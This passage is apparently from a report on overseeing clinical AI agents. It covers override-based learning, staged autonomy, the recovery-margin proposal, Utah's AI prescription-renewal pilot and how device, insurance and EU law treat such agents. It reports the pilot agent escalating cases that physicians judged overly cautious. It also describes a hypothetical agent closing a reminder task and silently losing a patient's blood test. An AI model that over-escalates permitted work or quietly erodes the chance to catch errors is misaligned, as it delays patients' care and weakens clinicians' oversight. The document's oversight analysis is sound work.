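Discarding the whole record may be too strict when the change is small, but nobody has a reliable way to decide how much of it to keep. Suppose a hospital counts each of 1,000 old cases as a fifth of a new one. With 250 clean cases on the new model, it would have the equivalent of 450, which lowers the bound from 1.2% to 0.7%, but the choice of a fifth would be a guess. Research on driverless cars offers more careful methods, but *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a fixed vehicle in a new environment, which is a different problem from a new model in the same hospital.

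A better use of the old cases is to run them through the new model and have people examine the proposals that differ. This can reveal many changes in a day, but not how patients would have responded to the new proposals. The Duke team requires similar regression testing after a model change, but its bench tests used only one model.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. Good performance can earn the agent more authority below the ceiling but can never raise the ceiling itself. This would remove an ambiguity in the Altitude design, where the agent's training can't change the risk threshold, but the agent could later make decisions alone that now require a clinician. With a fixed ceiling, a clinician would still decide whether to start a high-dose drug, however long the agent's record grew.

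### Learning from overrides

When clinicians override an agent, their decisions are evidence about whether to widen its permissions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026), the companion to the Altitude harness paper, proposes also using these overrides to train the agent. The system would record the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected it, what the clinician did instead, the payment arrangement and the patient's later outcome.

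The difficulty is that a clinician can override good advice. In the paper's main example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with heart failure. An experienced doctor may reject it because of a high potassium reading. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug may send the patient to a cardiologist to be safe. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit also has a financial reason to prefer the referral. If the database records only "rejected", all of these decisions look the same. Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides into five types:

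| Type | Reason for the override | How the system should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that is missing from the record | Improve the patient data |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information but disagrees | Improve the recommendations |
| Workflow | There is no time, staff or suitable tool | Leave it out of training |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | Add the rule to the system's information |
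| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Offer support and give the override less weight |

Clinicians rarely label their overrides, so software has to infer the type from their past choices, their colleagues' responses and any reason they select. A mistake here can remove good advice. If 70% of clinicians reject a correct recommendation because they are unsure how to carry it out, a system that counts every vote equally will learn to stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to weight each clinician's choices by an estimate of skill, κ, between 0 and 1:

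weight = β₀ + β₁κ

Whether this works depends on the constants, which the paper doesn't set. Suppose the 70% who reject the advice have a skill of 0.2 and the 30% who accept it have a skill of 0.9, with β₁ = 1. In a simple weighted vote, the good advice wins by 0.30 to 0.21 if β₀ = 0.1 but loses by 0.49 to 0.42 if β₀ = 0.5.

The system estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well its current model predicts their choices, so a doctor who rightly disagrees with the model may look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. That check is difficult because sicker patients may receive different treatment and do worse whatever the clinician decides. The weighting will also strengthen any bad habit that the most skilled clinicians share. The framework came from a single deployment, and Singh and colleagues have not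 yet reported test results.

Acceptances can also mislead. The paper describes a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, which makes the agent look reliable. Review with default could make the agent look even more reliable if the harness logged expired notices as acceptances.

A falling override rate is weak grounds for widening an agent's permissions. Suppose an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology. They reject the agent's referrals, and the agent learns to suggest fewer. Overrides then fall because there are fewer referrals to reject, while the patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring what the system has stopped suggesting, comparing its advice with guidelines and occasionally testing the suppressed suggestions on stored cases.

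### Earned autonomy and the chance of recovery

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, April 2026) describes a staged-autonomy framework. The system starts by monitoring cases and raising alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a limited part in operations within defined uses. It advances on evidence that includes the override rate, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how many escalations were necessary and how long reviews take. The paper leaves the thresholds for these measures to future research.

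Measures like these describe the system's performance across many patients, so they hardly change when one patient's situation becomes dangerous. In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed reducing the agent's authority over a particular patient's care as the chance of recovering from an error shrinks. They call the remaining opportunity to correct an error the recovery margin and divide it into three parts. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still allows an effective correction. Operational reserve is whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time. Epistemic reserve is whether the care team still has enough reliable information to see that something is wrong.

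Liu and Liu give the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, and is travelling when a test is due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, the agent postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the outreach task. Each step may be reasonable, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, nobody may notice that the test never happened. Each action can be reversed in the software, yet together they use up the time in which someone could have caught a dangerous result. Liu and Liu therefore distinguish the reversibility of a single action from the recoverability of the patient's care.

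The harness would keep the blood test open in a separate ledger, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone has reviewed a matching result. It would also cut the agent's authority while there was still time to act. Suppose the test can wait until Friday, and finding the patient, drawing blood and reviewing the result takes two days. With one day in reserve, the cutoff is Tuesday. If nobody has confirmed a test by then, the agent can no longer postpone the test or change the dose, but it can still call the patient and alert the anticoagulation service. Even after a better reading, the agent regains its authority only when a clinician explicitly restores it for a stated scope and period.

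A harness can combine staged autonomy and recoverability by always applying the stricter of the two limits. An agent with an excellent record could postpone most tests but not this one, and an agent still in shadow mode could not postpone any, however much time remained. This would also fit Altitude's rule for stalled patients, because the agent could keep phoning them but could no longer delay their care.

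Liu and Liu's proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the recovery margin as a clinical measure. Its practical weakness is that it hands cases to people when time is short. Under the proposal, a handover is complete only when a clinician has understood the case and accepted responsibility, so an unanswered alert goes to a backup service and the agent stays restricted. If staff can't keep up, Liu and Liu would give the agent less to do or add supervision rather than switch off the triggers.

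The rule could also treat patients unequally. Someone who lives two hours from a laboratory has less operational reserve than someone who lives next door, so the agent would lose authority sooner. That is safer if a clinician is ready to take over, but in a rural clinic with no one available, it could leave the patient with less care than before. Liu and Liu want hospitals to compare any restriction with the care the patient would receive instead.

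## Utah's test of AI prescription renewal

Utah is testing in live care whether an AI agent's performance justifies giving it wider permissions. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to renew some prescriptions online, for $4 each, through an agent made by the telehealth company Doctronic. Physicians check every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. They are due to check later renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually to check only a sample. The state has published the contract, some early results and its own doubts, which makes this the best-documented live case of widening an agent's permissions in stages.

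State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but under Utah's "regulatory sandbox", officials can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company and two state offices signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

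### What the agreement allows

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy pills to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also left injectable drugs off the list. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

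A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent health changes and any laboratory tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal.

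The agent must escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
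| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

Some accounts describe the first phase differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement refers to patients and doesn't divide them by drug class. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 for each would mean 2,250 reviews before release. The parties can amend the terms in writing, so they may have changed the count since signing.

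The conditions for moving between phases are much vaguer. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins. That would make 250 patients a minimum rather than an automatic trigger, but the letter doesn't define "consistent safety."

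### The first five months

The state released results from the first five months in May 2026. Converted to 1,000 cases, the percentages look like this:

| What happened | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
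| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic cites 97%, which counts every renewal that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second physician reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

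This rule can only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the objections. If second physicians had also read the approved renewals and objected to one in ten, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in about 82% of cases. The 91% is the better number to quote, since it at least describes one physician's view of every recommendation.

Even that figure has limits. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer would probably not know about it. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving the number of cases, but later figures suggest a few hundred renewals at most.

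The escalation results are more encouraging. About 31% of escalations were false alarms, a much lower share than hospitals see with drug-interaction warnings. The agent caught 193 of the 258 cases it should have escalated (75%) if every request for more information counts as one, and 193 of 215 (90%) if only the cases that both physicians rejected count. Both rates are probably too high, because reviewers miss errors too.

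The state and the company responded differently to the false alarms. State officials wrote that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that they weren't rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Removing all the false alarms would raise renewals from 720 to 807 per 1,000, but a looser cutoff would probably also let through some of the 193 cases that physicians wanted to see.

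### Where the other requests went

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the Utah public radio station KUER published the figures on October 22. From January through September, patients made 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That is at most 26%, compared with 72% in the state's release.

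Nonalgorithmic doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests. Under the agreement, a request can end because the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, because the drug isn't on the list, or because the case goes to a physician. Patients can also give up. A rough calculation suggests that most of these requests ended before the AI made any clinical recommendation. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, and completed all of those, 600 completed renewals would mean about 830 assessed cases, leaving nearly 1,500 requests unassessed. However, the escalation rate may have changed since May, and "completed" may exclude renewals that a physician finished.

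The two percentages probably have different denominators, which matters whenever a vendor reports how much work its agent handles alone. Altitude's 70% estimate, for example, could be a share of everything patients need or only of what reaches the final check.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026, although the company had told Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) that it expected to fully automate renewals before long. Nonalgorithmic's November account doesn't mention a move to phase 2. The pilot may not have reached 250 patients with a completed renewal by the end of September. That would require an average of about 2.4 renewals per patient, and Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, says many people come straight back to renew a second or third drug. The state may also have kept the pilot in phase 1 longer than the minimum.

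The same data include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If those came from fewer than 600 reviewed renewals, the rate was at least 2%. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but a physician had to approve each renewal during phase 1, so this record doesn't show what the AI would have done alone. Even with perfect follow-up, the true rate of adverse events could be 0.5% or more by the 3/n shortcut after so few cases, and the agreement requires the company to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of.

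### Administrative work or clinical judgment

Utah presents prescription renewal as a routine office task. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls renewal "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". In its proposal, Doctronic describes renewal similarly and argues that a low-risk encounter should face lighter regulation.

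The state's medical licensing board disagrees. Its chair told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports of its launch. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or may find a side effect or a new interaction. Without that assessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, or ACP, supported the board and added that a refill request can reveal that a patient's condition is getting worse.

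The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the data. In a separate statement reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and pointed out that the law hadn't required consultation.

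The reply gives a good reason not to stop phase 1, but the board also objected to the later phases. Physicians review renewals before release only in phase 1, so that review can't justify phases 2 and 3.

The board has the stronger case about what kind of work renewal is, and the other side's own documents support it. Doctronic promised in its proposal an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote in a May 6 memorandum that Doctronic was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". If a harness counts refills as operational work, as Singh and colleagues do, it could let an agent renew prescriptions without review. Utah has so far let Doctronic renew them only with a physician's approval.

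The state has a better argument based on how physicians handle renewals now. According to the memorandum, a covering doctor in many clinics works through a queue of requests and gives each one little attention. Even if renewal is a clinical decision, an agent that asks every patient about side effects may make it more thoroughly than a doctor clearing a queue at the end of the day. Utah also already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval.

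### What the agent can't see

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The May memorandum examines whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record, and acknowledges that this information matters most for long-term illness, the pilot's main target.

The office considered three options. A strict rule would allow renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. A softer rule would have Doctronic recommend these steps at the patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. The third was to change nothing. The office recommended the softer rule, mainly to protect access for people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

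The office's reasoning has two weak points. The strict rule would still have let people without a regular doctor renew their drugs after a free appointment, so it would have excluded fewer of them than the 22% suggests. The office also argued that records would add little safety because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it asks for current laboratory results before the agent renews the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests.

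In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient doesn't know that their kidneys have deteriorated, all their answers to the agent will sound normal. Neither a confidence score nor a physician reading the same transcript is likely to catch this.

The memorandum's proposals for individual drugs are more useful. The office wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. For blood thinners and the related drug clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bruising, bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would first get a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician review their case twice a year. A harness can enforce most of these rules with dates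 and checklists. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### Liability and a widening scope

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, examined Utah's contract with Doctronic in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). One of her concerns is who is responsible when a renewal causes harm. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing and conduct rules against Doctronic if the company follows the contract, and it gave similar protection to clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked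 out how to treat such claims, mostly because nobody has brought them.

State officials came to share part of this concern. In the May memorandum, they proposed removing a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also wanted to stop the company from applying its damages cap, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, to renewals in the pilot. For a patient who pays $4 at a time, that cap would usually be $200.

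Mello also warns about scope creep, in which approval of one limited use quickly leads to much broader ones. Events since then support the warning. Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. On October 5, 2026, a third, Nolla Health, began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne creams and gels, so the state went from renewals to new prescriptions in less than a year. Physicians review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before release, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Acne creams are milder than blood thinners, which may justify the shorter first phase. But Utah allowed AI to write new prescriptions before any results from Doctronic's autonomous phases had been published.

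The scope of a single pilot can also widen when a vendor changes its system after approval. Doctronic's agreement anticipates regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes, but it does not require an updated model to return to phase 1, even though a track record is evidence only about the version that produced it.

Oversight has improved in some respects as the programme has grown. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a newer renewal pilot by August AI ranks its drugs by risk, has clearer liability terms and will get an outside evaluation. HealthDay reports that August AI will need written approval before it reduces human review. The state has begun an independent check of Doctronic's results with ten volunteer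 clinicians, and its AI office now has a joint working group with the board.

### What the pilot can show without a control group

The pilot can show how often an agent escalates real requests, how often physicians agree with it, and whether a state will hold back permissions until it has evidence, but not whether patients do better or worse than they would have otherwise. That would require following a comparable group who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, which nobody is doing. Patients also choose whether to use Doctronic. Some may be organised people who would have got their pills anyway, while others may have no doctor and would have gone without. The May memorandum acknowledges that this unknown self-selection limits any conclusion about safety or effectiveness. About three months in, the state also had no robust evidence of benefit, as it had scheduled most measures of benefit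 for later phases.

Bounded autonomy in the full sense begins only in phase 2, and phase 3 would make problems much harder to find. Suppose the five-month rates held and 1,000 requests arrived in a month. Physicians would review all 1,000 in phase 1, but only the 280 escalated cases and up to 72 of the 720 renewals in phase 3, about two thirds fewer reviews. Two physicians would have rejected around 22 of those 720 renewals. A 10% sample would include about two of the 22, and physicians would review them only after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

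The state could learn more from phase 1 with little extra effort. Some reviewers could see the patient's full record without the AI's recommendation, which would reveal what the agent missed and reduce automation bias. Doctronic could also plant test requests that the agent should escalate.

A control group would need random assignment, for example by randomly sending half of the eligible requests to the AI and half to a telehealth physician. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, and the pilot would need several years to reach that number at its current pace. Testing the main promised benefit, that fewer patients run out of medicine, would take far fewer patients. If 30% of patients normally ran out and the AI cut this to 20%, a trial with about 290 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot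 received enough requests for a trial of that size in its first nine months.

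## Where the law draws the line

Utah had to waive its prescribing rules before Doctronic's agent could renew a prescription. An agent that only books appointments needs no such waiver, because lawmakers separated administrative software from clinical software before today's agents existed. However, the legal distinctions don't match a harness's division between operational and clinical actions, and they differ between device law, insurance law and European Union law.

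Suppose a clinic's phone agent does both kinds of work. It books and moves visits, makes reminder calls, and predicts who will miss an appointment in order to double-book those slots. It also asks callers about their symptoms and sorts them by whether they should go to an emergency department, need a visit today or can wait.

### Administrative software in American device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed that definition in December 2016. Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes software functions intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The statute's examples, reproduced in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), include billing, appointment schedules, admissions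 and population health management.

The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated parts. The phone agent's booking, reminders and double-booking would very likely fall outside the definition, but its symptom sorting needs a separate analysis. Classification depends on the purpose the maker intends, so a booking function stays administrative even if a wrong booking delays someone's treatment. Similarly, it stays operational under Singh and colleagues' definition.

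The list seems to cover two of the systems that earlier studies found to be unfair. One entry is the "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which is close to how the algorithm in Obermeyer's study chose patients for extra help. Software that double-books people with poor attendance records fits under another entry, appointment schedules. Makers of such functions need no FDA clearance and do not have to report adverse events. According to FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the reporting requirement applies even to low-risk devices that are exempt from review before sale.

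FDA can bring an excluded function back under device rules if it follows a set procedure and finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But that finding requires evidence of harm, and FDA gets less of it because makers of excluded software don't have to report harm.

### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients

A separate exclusion covers some software that gives clinical advice. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on January 29, a function escapes device rules only if it meets all four of these conditions:

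1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

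A reminder to a doctor that a diabetic patient is due for an HbA1c test can qualify for the exclusion. Software that gives recommendations to patients can't, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. The harness does almost the reverse, since it classifies contacting a patient as operational and advising a doctor about a drug as clinical.

Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. FDA reasons that someone who has to act at once can't properly review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that recommends whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre is therefore a device in FDA's view, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

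By the same logic, review with default for drug changes would probably be a device function, because a proposal that takes effect when the doctor says nothing does more than support the doctor's judgment. The Altitude design would then need FDA's attention for its standard dose increases, even for mild drugs.

The phone agent's symptom sorting is also a device function, since it tells callers where to seek care. Redesigning it to rank callers for a nurse probably wouldn't change that, because some of the decisions are urgent. FDA may still choose not to enforce device rules for it. The agency generally doesn't intend to enforce them for software that helps patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments, or that automates simple tasks for professionals. FDA's *Digital Health Policies and Public Health Solutions for COVID-19* lists a symptom questionnaire that recommends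 the most suitable type of health care facility, and FDA has included such questionnaires in the software for which it doesn't plan to enforce the rules.

That leniency looks less secure since August 18, 2026, when FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes rating each function on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, describes some of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department rates high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower that rating. FDA would also treat sending everyone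 to the emergency department as a harm.

The paper also recommends that developers test realistic conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and drift into directing what the patient does. This can happen in a reminder call if the patient mentions chest tightness. The vendor may intend the call as administrative support, but once the agent starts advising on the symptom, it is performing a different function.

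None of this is policy yet, and FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the paper says some agents may not be devices but doesn't explain how to tell which. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, says the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. For now, a vendor can be fairly confident that booking is unregulated, but has to guess how FDA would treat the symptom sorting.

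FDA can clear an agent that has narrow limits. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc that, as Innolitics describes it, wraps a conversational language model around a fixed protocol and works under clinicians' supervision. This design resembles a harness, and the fixed protocol probably made the device much easier to evaluate.

### Changing a regulated agent

If symptom sorting is a device function, its maker normally needs to make a new submission to FDA for any change, such as replacing the model, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be tested and released, and the risks they might bring. Covington notes that FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

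For the phone agent, a plan might allow retraining on new calls twice a year. The maker could commit to testing each version on 2,000 recorded calls and releasing it only if it caught at least 98% of the emergencies. The maker would not need a new submission for a version that passed.

*ClinGuard* argues that a deployment can meet this regime because its supervisory layer stays fixed while the agent changes. This is partly right, since numbered rules and a log of which version made each decision would help a maker prove that it had followed its plan. But a stable harness doesn't establish that a new model recognizes symptoms as well as the old one. The plans also apply only to devices, so a harness around an agent that only books appointments doesn't need one.

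In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) consider the plans better suited to planned, bounded changes than to unexpected shifts in the behaviour of large general-purpose models. A company that rents its model from another developer may have no control over when the model changes. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how device makers should detect and handle such updates.

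Wider permissions would be harder still to fit into a plan. Suppose a nurse confirms every urgency rating at launch, and the maker later wants the agent to act alone. That probably changes the device's intended use, which a plan generally has to keep constant, so the maker would need a new submission. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clean record is enough to give a regulated agent wider permissions.

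FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Circuit breakers and staged autonomy rely on roughly the same trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

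Insurance law lets software approve a treatment, but only a clinician may deny one on medical grounds.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. The software can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. Because the ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, it leaves room for automatic approval.

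Medicare applies a similar rule in its WISeR model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes and some implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision that a request does not meet coverage requirements. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a financial reason to reject requests. The clinician is meant to be a check on that incentive.

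Other states have since passed their own versions, and small differences in wording matter:

| State | In force | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | May not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland | October 2025 | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | May not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds |
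| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical denial individually, using independent judgment |

In Nebraska, an insurer has a good argument that it complied with the law if software flags a request as unnecessary and a doctor agrees. The same arrangement is riskier in Texas, because a court might find that the software partly made the decision. Texas expressly allows automated systems to provide administrative support, so insurers there still have to work out which uses count as support.

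The rule makes sense because a wrong denial usually does more harm than a wrong approval. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer usually loses some money, but if it wrongly denies one, a patient may go without a diagnosis. A wrong approval can injure a patient too, if it leads to an unnecessary implant. Automatic approval also affects who waits. If software approves 700 of 1,000 requests in seconds and sends 300 to clinicians, those 300 patients wait longer even if every request is eventually approved. The software could consistently send one group of patients to the slower queue without denying anyone.

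Requiring a clinician to make a decision doesn't ensure that they make it carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment and that the reviews took place after treatment. Laws such as Arizona's try to prevent rushed denials by requiring individual review, but to enforce that requirement, a regulator would need to see how long the reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software.

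None of these rules covers the phone agent, because it works for a clinic and doesn't decide what insurance will pay for. But it could postpone a heart failure visit by three weeks with no clinician involved, delaying care just as an insurer could. A clinic could voluntarily build the insurance rule into its harness. The agent could then offer an earlier visit on its own, but a person would have to approve cancelling a visit or moving it past the date the clinician set.

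### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a healthcare agent is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as classifying emergency calls, prioritizing ambulance dispatch, triaging patients for emergency care, or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

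Ordinary appointment booking isn't on the list. Official EU guidance also treats hospital appointment-scheduling systems as outside the medical device rules, so European and American law largely agree on this point.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform "a narrow procedural task" or only prepare for an assessment by a person. The Act's examples include sorting incoming documents and spotting duplicate applications. The exemption resembles the operational category but has a much smaller role. A booking agent doesn't need it, because booking isn't a listed use. The symptom sorter might need it but probably doesn't qualify, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and using someone's personal data to evaluate their health generally counts as profiling.

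The sorter may be high-risk under Annex III if it does emergency triage. Telling a caller with chest pain to go to an emergency department looks like emergency triage, but choosing between a visit today and one next week on a routine line is less clearly so. A sorter outside Annex III may still be high-risk as a medical device, because software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to a device class that needs outside assessment. The narrow-task exemption doesn't apply to the medical device route.

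Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, so bounded autonomy could comply. A clinic that gives one nurse 400 escalations a day would have more trouble showing that its oversight is effective. The clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

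These duties aren't in force yet. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. In general, a system on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors change their models often, so the meaning of "significantly" will strongly affect how many of these older systems are covered.

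Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty applies even to systems that handle booking.

| What the phone agent does | American device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Books and moves visits | Excluded as administrative support | Not high-risk, but callers must know it is an AI |
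| Makes reminder calls | Very likely excluded, until it advises on symptoms | Not high-risk, but patients must know it is an AI |
| Predicts missed visits and double-books | Very likely excluded | Not high-risk |
| Sorts callers by urgency | A device, though FDA may not enforce its rules | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Whether operational software needs outside scrutiny

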